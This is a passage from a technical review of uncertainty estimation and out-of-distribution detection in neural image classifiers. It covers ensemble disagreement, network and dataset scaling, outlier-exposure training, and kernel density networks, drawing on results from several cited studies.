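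Network size produced a clearer violation. Moving to a larger network never raised a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty on MNIST, and raised it in only 15% of steps on CIFAR-10. These counts, like those in the table, come from in-distribution images, so they don't show how uncertainty about OOD images changed.

Fellaji and colleagues conclude that only a poor approximation of the Bayesian posterior can cause the rise, because their theorem shows that the exact posterior produces no rise on average. But that guarantee can fail on real data if the prior is badly chosen.

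### Training the members to disagree

The conflictual ensembles in the table use a loss that Fellaji and colleagues designed to restore disagreement when data are scarce. Each network has its own favoured class $c$ and minimises

$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\log P(y \mid x, \theta) + \lambda \log P(c \mid x, \theta)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second rewards the network for giving some probability to its favoured class $c$ on every training image. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it has the same effect as adding one false example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. An ensemble for CIFAR-10 has ten networks, one favouring each class. Each network is meant to lean towards its own class whenever the data don't determine the answer.

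This raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 41.67% to 98.33%, or 59 of 60 steps. Epistemic uncertainty also rose with network size at every step on CIFAR-10, although the loss wasn't designed for that. Accuracy stayed about the same.

The effect on OOD detection was smaller. Averaged over all network and training set sizes, AUROC rose from 69.1% to 74.2% for CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers, and from 77.2% to 78.2% for house-number networks tested on CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks tested on clothes, it fell from 88.3% to 86.2%. So an ensemble whose uncertainty falls reliably with more data may not be much better at recognising unfamiliar images.

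The formula suggests a reason. For a familiar image whose class is certain, the loss is lowest when a network gives its favoured class a probability of 0.048 and the correct class 0.952. Ten networks that do this have an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.10 nats, which more data does not remove. For an image on which every network falls back on the class frequencies, shifted towards its favoured class, each network gives that class 0.143 and every other class 0.095. Epistemic uncertainty is then only 0.009 nats, so the networks' predictions differ less on this image than on the familiar one.

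Ten slight preferences alone therefore can't explain why conflictual ensembles had such high epistemic uncertainty, which averaged 0.51 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.10 for ordinary ensembles. Fellaji and colleagues suggest that flexible networks amplify the preferences, which would also explain why uncertainty rose with network size.

### Why wide networks agree

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a wide network may already behave like an ensemble. Kirsch first tested real ensembles, dividing 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups that ranged in size from one network to 12. Kirsch averaged the predictions within each group and measured epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between groups. On images of house numbers, this disagreement shrank as the groups got larger, even though the 24 networks stayed the same.

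Averages of many predictions differ less than single predictions do. If the probability that one network gives to a class has a standard deviation of 0.3 across networks, the average of 12 independent networks has a standard deviation of only 0.09. The disagreement still exists, but most of it is now inside the groups. If $I$ is the group and $J$ the member within it, the total epistemic uncertainty splits exactly into

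$$I(Y; I, J) = I(Y; I) + I(Y; J \mid I)$$

The first term on the right is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the disagreement within them. The first term approaches zero as the groups grow. When Kirsch used only the disagreement between groups to detect house numbers, detection got somewhat worse with larger groups.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a wide network, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. The units may respond very differently to an unfamiliar image, but their differences partly cancel in the sum. Separately trained wide networks would then give similar answers, as large groups do.

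Kirsch trained ensembles of ten MLPs on MNIST to test whether wider networks agree more. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had layers 128 times as wide.

| | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty on digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Epistemic uncertainty on clothes | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC for detecting clothes | 0.824 | 0.848 |

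Epistemic uncertainty on the unfamiliar images halved even though the amount of training data stayed the same. Detection still improved slightly, probably because uncertainty on familiar digits fell further, by about three quarters. AUROC alone would not show that disagreement on the unfamiliar images had fallen.

Kirsch also searched one wide network for ten smaller networks within it. The search chose which of the original weights each smaller network kept, so that the ten differed as much as possible while still classifying the training digits well. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But because the search selects for difference, the result doesn't show that the intact network works by averaging such parts. Kirsch also regards the result as consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

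A theory of infinitely wide networks offers some support. As Kirsch describes it, every random initialization leads to the same function, though Kirsch calls the connection speculative. Young's analysis of linear models suggests the opposite, because the random initial weights still affect predictions in directions the training data don't cover.

The arithmetic of the decomposition may also contribute. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an ensemble's average prediction is nearly certain, most of the remaining uncertainty has to be aleatoric. Suppose the average probabilities of two classes are 0.999 and 0.001. In an ensemble of two, disagreement is greatest if one network gives the second class 0 and the other gives it 0.002. Even then, only 9% of the total uncertainty is epistemic.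 With ten networks, one can give the second class 0.01 while the rest give it 0, and the epistemic share can reach 29%.

Networks that are all certain of the same class therefore have a low epistemic share, and larger networks tend to be more certain. Christensen and colleagues trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters on seven classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST and used the other three classes as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, both parts of the uncertainty fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20%. OOD detection improved, as it did in Kirsch's experiment. Training length also varied with network size, from 200 to 1,200 epochs, so size may not be the only cause.

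This limit doesn't apply when confident networks predict different classes, so it can't explain why large networks would predict the same class for an unfamiliar image.

### Larger datasets and language models

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks and vision transformers on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and several Bayesian approximations. In most cases, epistemic uncertainty fell with training set size roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same percentage.

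This is consistent with the rise that Fellaji and Pennerath found below a thousand images, because the smallest subset in the main comparison of residual networks on CIFAR-10 had 12,500 images, a quarter of the training set. Those tests used only four training set sizes over a fourfold range, which is too little to distinguish a power law from many other declining curves.

Rosso and colleagues found the same trend when they tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images. Some of that fall may be justified, because a blurred photograph of a truck still has a correct label and a network with more training data is more likely to find it. Greater agreement on a single class would be a mistake for a house number, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

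The trend also depended on the training method. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss, epistemic uncertainty from dropout rose with more data. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2, uncertainty stayed flat however much data they used. They think this is because Phi-2 had already been trained on so much text that the small fine-tuning sets made little difference.

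In the same study, epistemic uncertainty rose with the size of residual networks under one Bayesian approximation but hardly changed under dropout. It fell with the size of vision transformers. Agreement between large networks is therefore common but not universal, and part of it may come from the method used to estimate uncertainty.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement between language models predicting the next piece of text as the amount by which combining the models' predictions lowers the loss. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters reduced this disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family.

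The researchers could cleanly vary the amount of training text only in small models they trained themselves. In those models, disagreement changed little after about 25 bytes of training text per parameter. In the larger public models, disagreement was higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text, but even on the specialised material it fell with model size.

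Disagreement between models can't reveal errors that they all share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat all the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid as epistemic. They divide it into a visible part, which combining the models removes, and an invisible part, which remains. In their fits, the invisible part shrank faster than the visible part as model size increased, so the visible part became a larger share of the avoidable loss even as disagreement fell. How much that share grew depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

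Disagreement's rising share of avoidable loss in the language study is compatible with the falling epistemic share in Christensen and colleagues' image networks, because the two shares have different denominators. The epistemic share is disagreement divided by total uncertainty, which includes uncertainty present in every network's predictions, rather than by avoidable loss alone.

The members of an ensemble can also keep agreeing as their errors increase. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of linked points. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Under covariate shift, their errors grew, but combining their predictions improved the log loss by less than 3%.

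### When the network grows with the training set

Developers often use larger networks when they have more data, and the two changes can affect epistemic uncertainty differently. In CIFAR-10 experiments with MLPs, Fellaji and Pennerath found the highest epistemic uncertainty when network size and training set size increased together, and OOD detection worked well when both were large. When a small network was trained on more data, its epistemic uncertainty became lower on house numbers than on familiar images.

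On MNIST, both changes lowered epistemic uncertainty, so combining them should lower it further than either alone. The language models again differed. Model size had a slow but steady effect, while more text made little difference after early training.

In Kirsch's experiment, making the networks wider halved epistemic uncertainty on images of clothes with no extra training data. When a larger successor to a system is also trained on more data, a drop in epistemic uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the data caused it. An experiment needs to vary network size and training set size separately, as the grids of MLPs did.

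Greater agreement between networks could also weaken one benefit of ensembles. Fort and colleagues found that averaging several networks shrinks the regions of confident predictions. This happens only to the extent that the networks differ, so if larger networks differ less, averaging five of them would reduce confidence on unfamiliar images less than averaging five small ones.

### Low disagreement does not mean high confidence

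An ensemble may become less confident about an unfamiliar image even if a larger training set lowers its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks trained on little data give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, and after training on more data they give 0.62 and 0.58. Epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.168 to 0.001 nats, but the ensemble's confidence also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60.

Young proved that in a more extreme case, where training brings every network to the best possible prediction given the data, the networks agree even when the data don't settle the answer. In Young's example of the hidden bit, the best prediction for the unfamiliar input is 0.5 for each label, so every network outputs 0.5. The ensemble's confidence is then as low as it can be, but its measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, although all of the real uncertainty is epistemic.

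An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal when all the members favour the same class. If more data made ten networks agree on the class of a house number while their individual confidence stayed at 0.80, the ensemble's confidence would rise to 0.80. If their individual confidence fell to 0.60, the ensemble's confidence could be no higher than 0.60, even if they all agreed. The effect of a larger training set on an ensemble's overconfidence therefore depends partly on how it changes each network's confidence, which can't be inferred from epistemic uncertainty alone.

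## Experiments that change the variety of the training data

Developers who enlarge a training set usually also make it more varied. They may add classes, pretrain the network on a broad collection of images, or include examples labelled as out-of-distribution. Any of these can reduce the network's confidence on a fixed set of test images. But adding classes also makes softmax divide probability among more outputs, and adding images can bring the test images into the training distribution. A drop in confidence on one test set therefore may not extend to other out-of-distribution images.

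### Ten classes compared with a hundred

Dey and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained vision transformer separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network is the one with an OCE of 0.87 and an average confidence of 0.97 on house numbers. The CIFAR-100 network had an OCE of 0.20, and adding back its largest class frequency, 0.01, gives an average confidence of 0.21. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, and they fitted each network on 70% of them, so training set size can't explain the difference.

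| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, trained on CIFAR-10 | Average confidence, trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Photographs from the other CIFAR dataset | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Uniform noise | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The CIFAR-100 network was less confident than the CIFAR-10 network on all three kinds of image, but the gap was unusually large for house numbers. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on house numbers than on the CIFAR-10 photographs it misclassified, where its confidence averaged 0.76.

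Part of the gap comes from the number of classes. Suppose one class's logit exceeds each of the others by the same amount. With ten classes, a lead of 5.7 gives a confidence of 0.97. With a hundred classes, the same lead gives only 0.75, because 99 other classes take a share of the probability instead of nine. The measured confidence of 0.21 corresponds to a lead of 3.3, so this rough calculation suggests that the logits were also closer together.

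The same calculation gives the opposite result for the residual networks of Hein and colleagues. Their average confidences on house numbers, 0.80 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 after training on CIFAR-100, correspond to leads of 3.6 and 4.9. The lead grew, and confidence fell only because more classes shared the probability. The calculation assumes that all the other logits are equal, but real logits vary more. If only five classes have high logits for an image, confidence is nearly the same with ten classes as with a hundred. Still, the two studies give no consistent sign that extra classes shrink the logits themselves.

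The transformers also differed in the number of training images per class (3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 350 for CIFAR-100) and in accuracy (98.1% and 86.7%). A network that often splits its probability between similar classes, such as maple and oak trees, may also split it when shown an image of a house number.

The CIFAR-100 transformer was also worse calibrated on familiar images, with an ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.01. Dey and colleagues tried two standard corrections. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.04 but raised average confidence on house numbers from 0.21 to 0.48. Sigmoid regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, reduced the ECE to 0.02 and left confidence on house numbers at 0.21. Two versions of one network can therefore be about equally well calibrated on familiar images while one is more than twice as confident as the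 other on unfamiliar images.

Lower confidence didn't clearly improve detection. On house numbers, the CIFAR-100 network had a higher AUROC than the CIFAR-10 network (0.91 vs. 0.88), but also a higher FPR@95 (0.39 vs. 0.10). The CIFAR-100 network gives many in-distribution photographs low confidence too, so the threshold has to be low for 95% of in-distribution photographs to pass, and more house numbers pass as well.

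*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that detectors using the largest softmax probability and detectors using the largest logit often perform similarly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest logit can be substantially better. This fits the idea that softmax confidence becomes harder to interpret as the number of classes grows.

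Apart from any effect on softmax, extra classes may help by making the network learn more features. Li and colleagues trained a residual network on only airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since the task didn't require it to tell them apart. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. In a second experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Adding cats to that training set would force the network to learn some features of animals, which might distinguish dogs from trucks.

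A cleaner experiment would keep the images fixed and change only the labels. CIFAR-100's 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups, so researchers could train one network on the group labels and another on the class labels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes in their benchmark, but they rank detection methods and don't compare average confidence.

### Pretraining on a broad collection of images

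Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan studied pretraining in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Li and colleagues cite that paper as part of the evidence that larger models and larger pretraining sets reliably improve scores on OOD benchmarks, and then examine how far the improvement goes.

One study compared 54 image models from nine architecture families, with six kinds of pretraining that ranged from none beyond ImageNet to a billion Instagram images. It used softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images, which were textures and images from a collection called ImageNet-OOD. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unfamiliar images better, and the relationship was nearly linear among the less accurate models. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the choice of pretraining data had a larger effect.

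Transformers and ConvNeXt models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21k had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than their closest competitors, although their accuracy was nearly the same. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These models had therefore already trained on the kinds of object that the benchmark counts as unfamiliar.

Such an image belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, so the justified confidence under the OCE convention is still 0.001. But the training data now includes something similar, so success on the image is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle objects absent from both datasets.

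In a separate comparison of 12 models, Li and colleagues tried to measure how much error remains at the largest scale. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do, and treated its remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses those features. This error was still more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, because some unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones.

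Real detectors fell short of this limit, largely because they also use features that don't help. When the researchers restricted a distance-based detector in four ImageNet models to the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Broad pretraining adds useful features, but a detector still can't select the ones that matter for the next unfamiliar image.

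With softmax confidence as the score, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD was 0.83 for a small residual network trained only on ImageNet and 0.56 for the largest DINOv2 model. On textures, the figures were 0.71 and 0.48. These results don't show whether average confidence fell.

Two studies report average confidence for six combinations of training data and test images. Hein and colleagues trained residual networks from scratch, while Dey and colleagues used transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

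| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, from scratch | Average confidence, pretrained | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
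| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The pretrained networks separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better in all six cases and were less confident on the unfamiliar images in five. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, where the pretrained transformer had higher average confidence but an FPR@95 of 0.10 instead of 0.78. It must have been even more confident on most CIFAR-10 photographs than on the house numbers, so a threshold could separate them. A pretrained network can therefore be better at detecting unfamiliar images and also more overconfident on them.

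The table can't show that pretraining caused the other five differences, because the networks also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. In four of the five, the test images were CIFAR photographs of the kinds of animals and vehicles that ImageNet also contains. On house numbers, which are not an ImageNet class, the pretrained transformer was more confident in one case and less confident in the other.

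### Penalising confidence on outside images

Several methods penalise confidence on a second set of training images, known as outliers, that come from outside the known classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the confidence loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

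The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled training images. The second is an average over the outliers, and it is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, as the uniform distribution $U$ does. The constant $\beta$ weights the second term.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), replaces the KL divergence with the cross-entropy between $U$ and the network's probabilities. With $K$ classes, the two losses differ only by the constant $\log K$, so they have the same gradient. The practical difference is that outlier exposure takes its outliers from large existing image collections.

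Hein and colleagues used noise as outliers, so they did not have to choose a collection. Their adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

For each noise image $z$, the method searches for a nearby image $u$, with each pixel changed by at most $\epsilon = 0.3$, on which the network is as confident as possible. Training then reduces the network's confidence on $u$. Without the search ($\epsilon = 0$), the method is called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). In both methods, half of each training batch was noise.

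As a network approaches certainty, the KL penalty keeps growing, while the penalty of Hein and colleagues levels off. If a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the KL penalty is 1.85 and the penalty of Hein and colleagues is 2.21 above its minimum. If the others get only a millionth each, the KL penalty rises to 10.1, while the other penalty can never be more than 2.30 above its minimum.

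### Which unfamiliar images the penalty reaches

CEDA and ACET left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. Their effect on average confidence varied greatly between test sets.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
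| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

Confidence on noise fell to the minimum, as expected after training on the same kind of noise. The drop on house numbers is more impressive because neither method used them in training. But confidence hardly changed on three collections of ordinary photographs. Hein and colleagues found the same pattern for a network trained on handwritten digits. ACET cut the network's average confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on images of clothes, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images.

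Lee and colleagues used real photographs as outliers. They trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers, and on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The table gives AUROC with ordinary training and with the confidence loss.

| Test images | Trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 as outliers | Trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The outlier dataset | 62.6% to 99.9% | 46.6% to 99.9% |
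| TinyImageNet photographs | 64.6% to 100.0% | 39.6% to 31.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 61.8% to 100.0% | 40.7% to 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 72.0% to 100.0% | 10.2% to 14.1% |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished house numbers almost perfectly from its own classes but became worse at distinguishing two collections of photographs that it had not seen. Testing it only on other house numbers would have suggested that the problem was solved. When the two datasets swapped roles, detection improved on every collection tested. CIFAR-10 photographs are varied and have more in common with other photographs than with digits, so a network can learn to separate all of these photographs from house numbers.

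Outlier exposure also worked unevenly in the transformers that Dey and colleagues tested. In the transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, it lowered OCE from 0.87 to 0.04 on house numbers, but only from 0.47 to 0.29 on CIFAR-100. In the one fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it left OCE at 0.20 on house numbers and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.23 to 0.28.

ACET did worse. It nearly eliminated the CIFAR-10 transformer's overconfidence on noise, but OCE on house numbers rose from 0.87 to 0.90 for that model and from 0.20 to 0.58 for the CIFAR-100 transformer. These increases conflict with the drop that Hein and colleagues measured in residual networks. Dey and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to differences in architecture, test sets and outliers, which is plausible but hard to check from these experiments.

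### Outliers near the data and inputs far from it

Nobody can collect outliers from every part of image space. Dividing each side of a square into ten intervals gives 100 cells, so 100 points can cover it. Dividing each of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 image space in the same way gives $10^{3072}$ cells. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed placing the outliers close to the training data, hoping that this would also lower the classifier's confidence farther away.

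One illustration used two classes in a plane, bounded by a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the network was still overconfident in areas near the training data. It was confident only around the labelled points when the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20.

For images, a generator was trained alongside the classifier to produce outliers at the edge of the training data, so no outside photographs were needed. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, the share of LSUN scenes rejected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 46.3% to 98.9% for the network trained on house numbers.

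Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the experiment in the plane and found that training on nearby outliers did not reliably lower confidence farther away. Their classes were two round clusters centred at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis. They trained a similar network with outliers just outside the clusters and tested it across the large square, where many distant points received high confidence. Networks with sigmoid units had the same problem to a lesser degree.

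The theorem of Hein and colleagues explains why this can happen. A penalty applied near the data can make the logits equal there, but it doesn't control how fast they diverge farther away.

It isn't obvious why the smaller square was enough for Lee and colleagues. Their outliers covered a wide area around the clusters, while Vernekar and colleagues used outliers close to the edge, so Lee and colleagues' network may have had more examples constraining its outer slopes. Both experiments are small, and the result could also vary between training runs.

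Drawing the outliers from the entire square, which is feasible in two dimensions, removed the overconfidence far from the data. So did keeping the nearby outliers but giving them their own reject class. Far from the data, a ReLU network's confidence still approaches 100% for the class whose logit grows fastest, but if that is the reject class, the input is correctly rejected. Vernekar and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the reject class's logit will grow fastest. They also found that, even in two dimensions, the generator left gaps along the edges of the clusters.

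### Gains from recognising a dataset

A network or detector trained with outliers may learn what is peculiar to the outlier dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the reported improvement in detection comes from this. They fitted detectors to the features of already trained networks (11 on ImageNet and six architectures on CIFAR-100) and did not retrain any classifiers on outliers.

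Researchers usually fit a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. Lee and Kang compared this with fitting the detector on every OOD dataset except the one used for testing. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset left out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
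| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

For ImageNet, a detector that used all the features seemed to improve AUROC by almost ten points, but the gain was only about a quarter as large on a new dataset. For CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of nearly 14 points became a loss of six. The single constant still worked on new data, because one number can hold very little information about a particular dataset.

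Giving the detector more parameters didn't explain the gap. Lee and Kang gave two detectors the same list of distances from an image to each class, but sorted the list for one of them from smallest to largest. Only the unsorted list shows which class an image is near. If images from one OOD dataset tend to fall close to "truck", a detector can learn that, but it's useless for a dataset whose images fall close to "bird". On ImageNet, the gap between the two tests was 8.33 points with the unsorted list and 3.11 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 with the unsorted list and 6.83 with the sorted one.

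For linear detectors, the gap has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average familiar image to the average image of the test dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. With lengths and angles adjusted for how the features vary together, the gap is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

The gap is measured as the number of standard deviations between familiar and unfamiliar scores, rather than in AUROC. For a shift of length 2, a detector trained on the dataset can reach an AUROC of 92%. If the detector was trained only on the other datasets, its AUROC is 90% when the cosine is 0.91, the average for measurements that don't indicate which class an input is near, and 72% when the cosine is 0.42, the average for measurements that do. Across 274 combinations of network and measurement, the formula's predictions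 had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

These results concern ranking by a separate detector, so they can't be carried over directly to average confidence after outlier exposure. But a network that is itself trained on outliers is at least as free as a separate detector to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. The CIFAR-10 network that Lee and colleagues trained with house numbers as outliers behaved as one would expect if it had learned such peculiarities.

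### When the border of the familiar moves

Training on outliers seems to lower a network's confidence on a new kind of image when the outliers and the new images share features that the known classes lack. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network also assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class. The outliers didn't help with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

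Out-of-distribution images that share features with the known classes are harder to handle. For example, CIFAR-10 includes dogs and CIFAR-100 includes wolves. If training lowers confidence on everything that looks like a wolf, it will lower it on some dogs too. This may be why methods that greatly improved results on noise and house numbers helped so little on CIFAR-100.

Training with outliers can also make a network treat images from the classes it knows as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using a large set of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the unfamiliar datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. However, the network was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained without outlier exposure, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower on corrupted images and on photographs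 of the same classes from other collections.

More varied outliers should help, and Lee and Kang found some evidence that they do. The gap between seen and unseen datasets shrank as they added OOD datasets to their detectors' fitting set one at a time, and it was still shrinking at the largest number available. They had only five OOD datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, so they could not show whether the gap would ever close.

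## Modified networks as tests of the explanation

Hein and colleagues' theorem attributes overconfidence far from the training data to logits that keep growing apart in the outermost linear regions. If that is right, changing how a network extrapolates should lower its confidence there, even without training on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tried at least three such changes, and all three lower confidence far from the training data. Results on unfamiliar photographs are mixed, and some of the improvement there comes from training on outlier images.

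### A Gaussian for each populated region

Dey and colleagues build their kernel density network from a trained network, called the parent. They keep the parent's linear regions but discard the affine function in each one.

The method groups the training examples by their on-off pattern and fits a Gaussian $G_r$ to each region $r$ that contains any. Examples from regions with similar patterns also contribute to the fit, with less weight. For a new input $x$, the method finds the populated region whose pattern is most similar and estimates how likely each class $y$ is to produce such an input:

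$$f_y(x) = \frac{n_{ry}}{n_y}\,G_r(x) + \frac{b}{\log n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_y$ the number in class $y$, $n_{ry}$ the (weighted) number of those in region $r$, and $b$ a constant. Bayes' rule then combines these densities with the class frequencies $P(y)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{f_y(x)\,P(y)}{\sum_k f_k(x)\,P(k)}$$

The Gaussian lowers confidence only in combination with the constant $b/\log n$. All the classes share the same $G_r(x)$, so without the constant $G_r(x)$ would cancel, and the prediction would equal the class proportions in the nearest region at any distance, much as in a random forest. With the constant, each density approaches $b/\log n$ as $x$ moves away and the Gaussian fades, so the prediction returns to $P(y)$.

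Dey and colleagues prove that this happens as the distance to the nearest training example grows without limit, provided the Gaussians' widths are bounded and not zero. OCE then approaches zero. They give no guarantee at any finite distance and argue that no such guarantee could hold for every training distribution.

For images, they fit the Gaussians to an encoder's features rather than to the pixels, so "far" means far from the training images in feature space.

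### Circles, rectangles and ellipses

Dey and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish circles from rectangles. The training set had 2,000 circles of radius 10 and 2,000 rectangles of 20 by 50 pixels, all the same shade of grey and placed at random on a black background. They then tested gradual changes to these images by making the shapes lighter or darker, blending circles with rectangles pixel by pixel, and stretching or squeezing circles into ellipses. In all three tests, the kernel network became less confident as the test images became less like the training images, while the parent network remained overconfident.

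Brightening a shape on a black background multiplies the whole image by a constant, which moves it along one of the theorem's rays. Darkening moves the image back towards the origin, and stretching a circle doesn't follow a ray. The parent was also overconfident on darkened and stretched images, so the theorem explains only part of the result. Lower confidence isn't always an improvement, because some altered images, such as a slightly brighter circle, still belong to their original class.

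The researchers also fitted kernel networks to the pretrained vision transformers whose overconfidence they had measured.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | OCE, parent | OCE, kernel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
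| CIFAR-100 | noise | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| House numbers | noise | 0.36 | 0.12 |

OCE fell in every case, without the use of any outlier images. Accuracy fell slightly, from 98.1% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10, from 86.7% to 85.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.5% to 92.8% on house numbers. Some overconfidence remained. With 100 classes, an OCE of 0.12 means an average confidence of 0.13, which is 13 times the justified value of 0.01.

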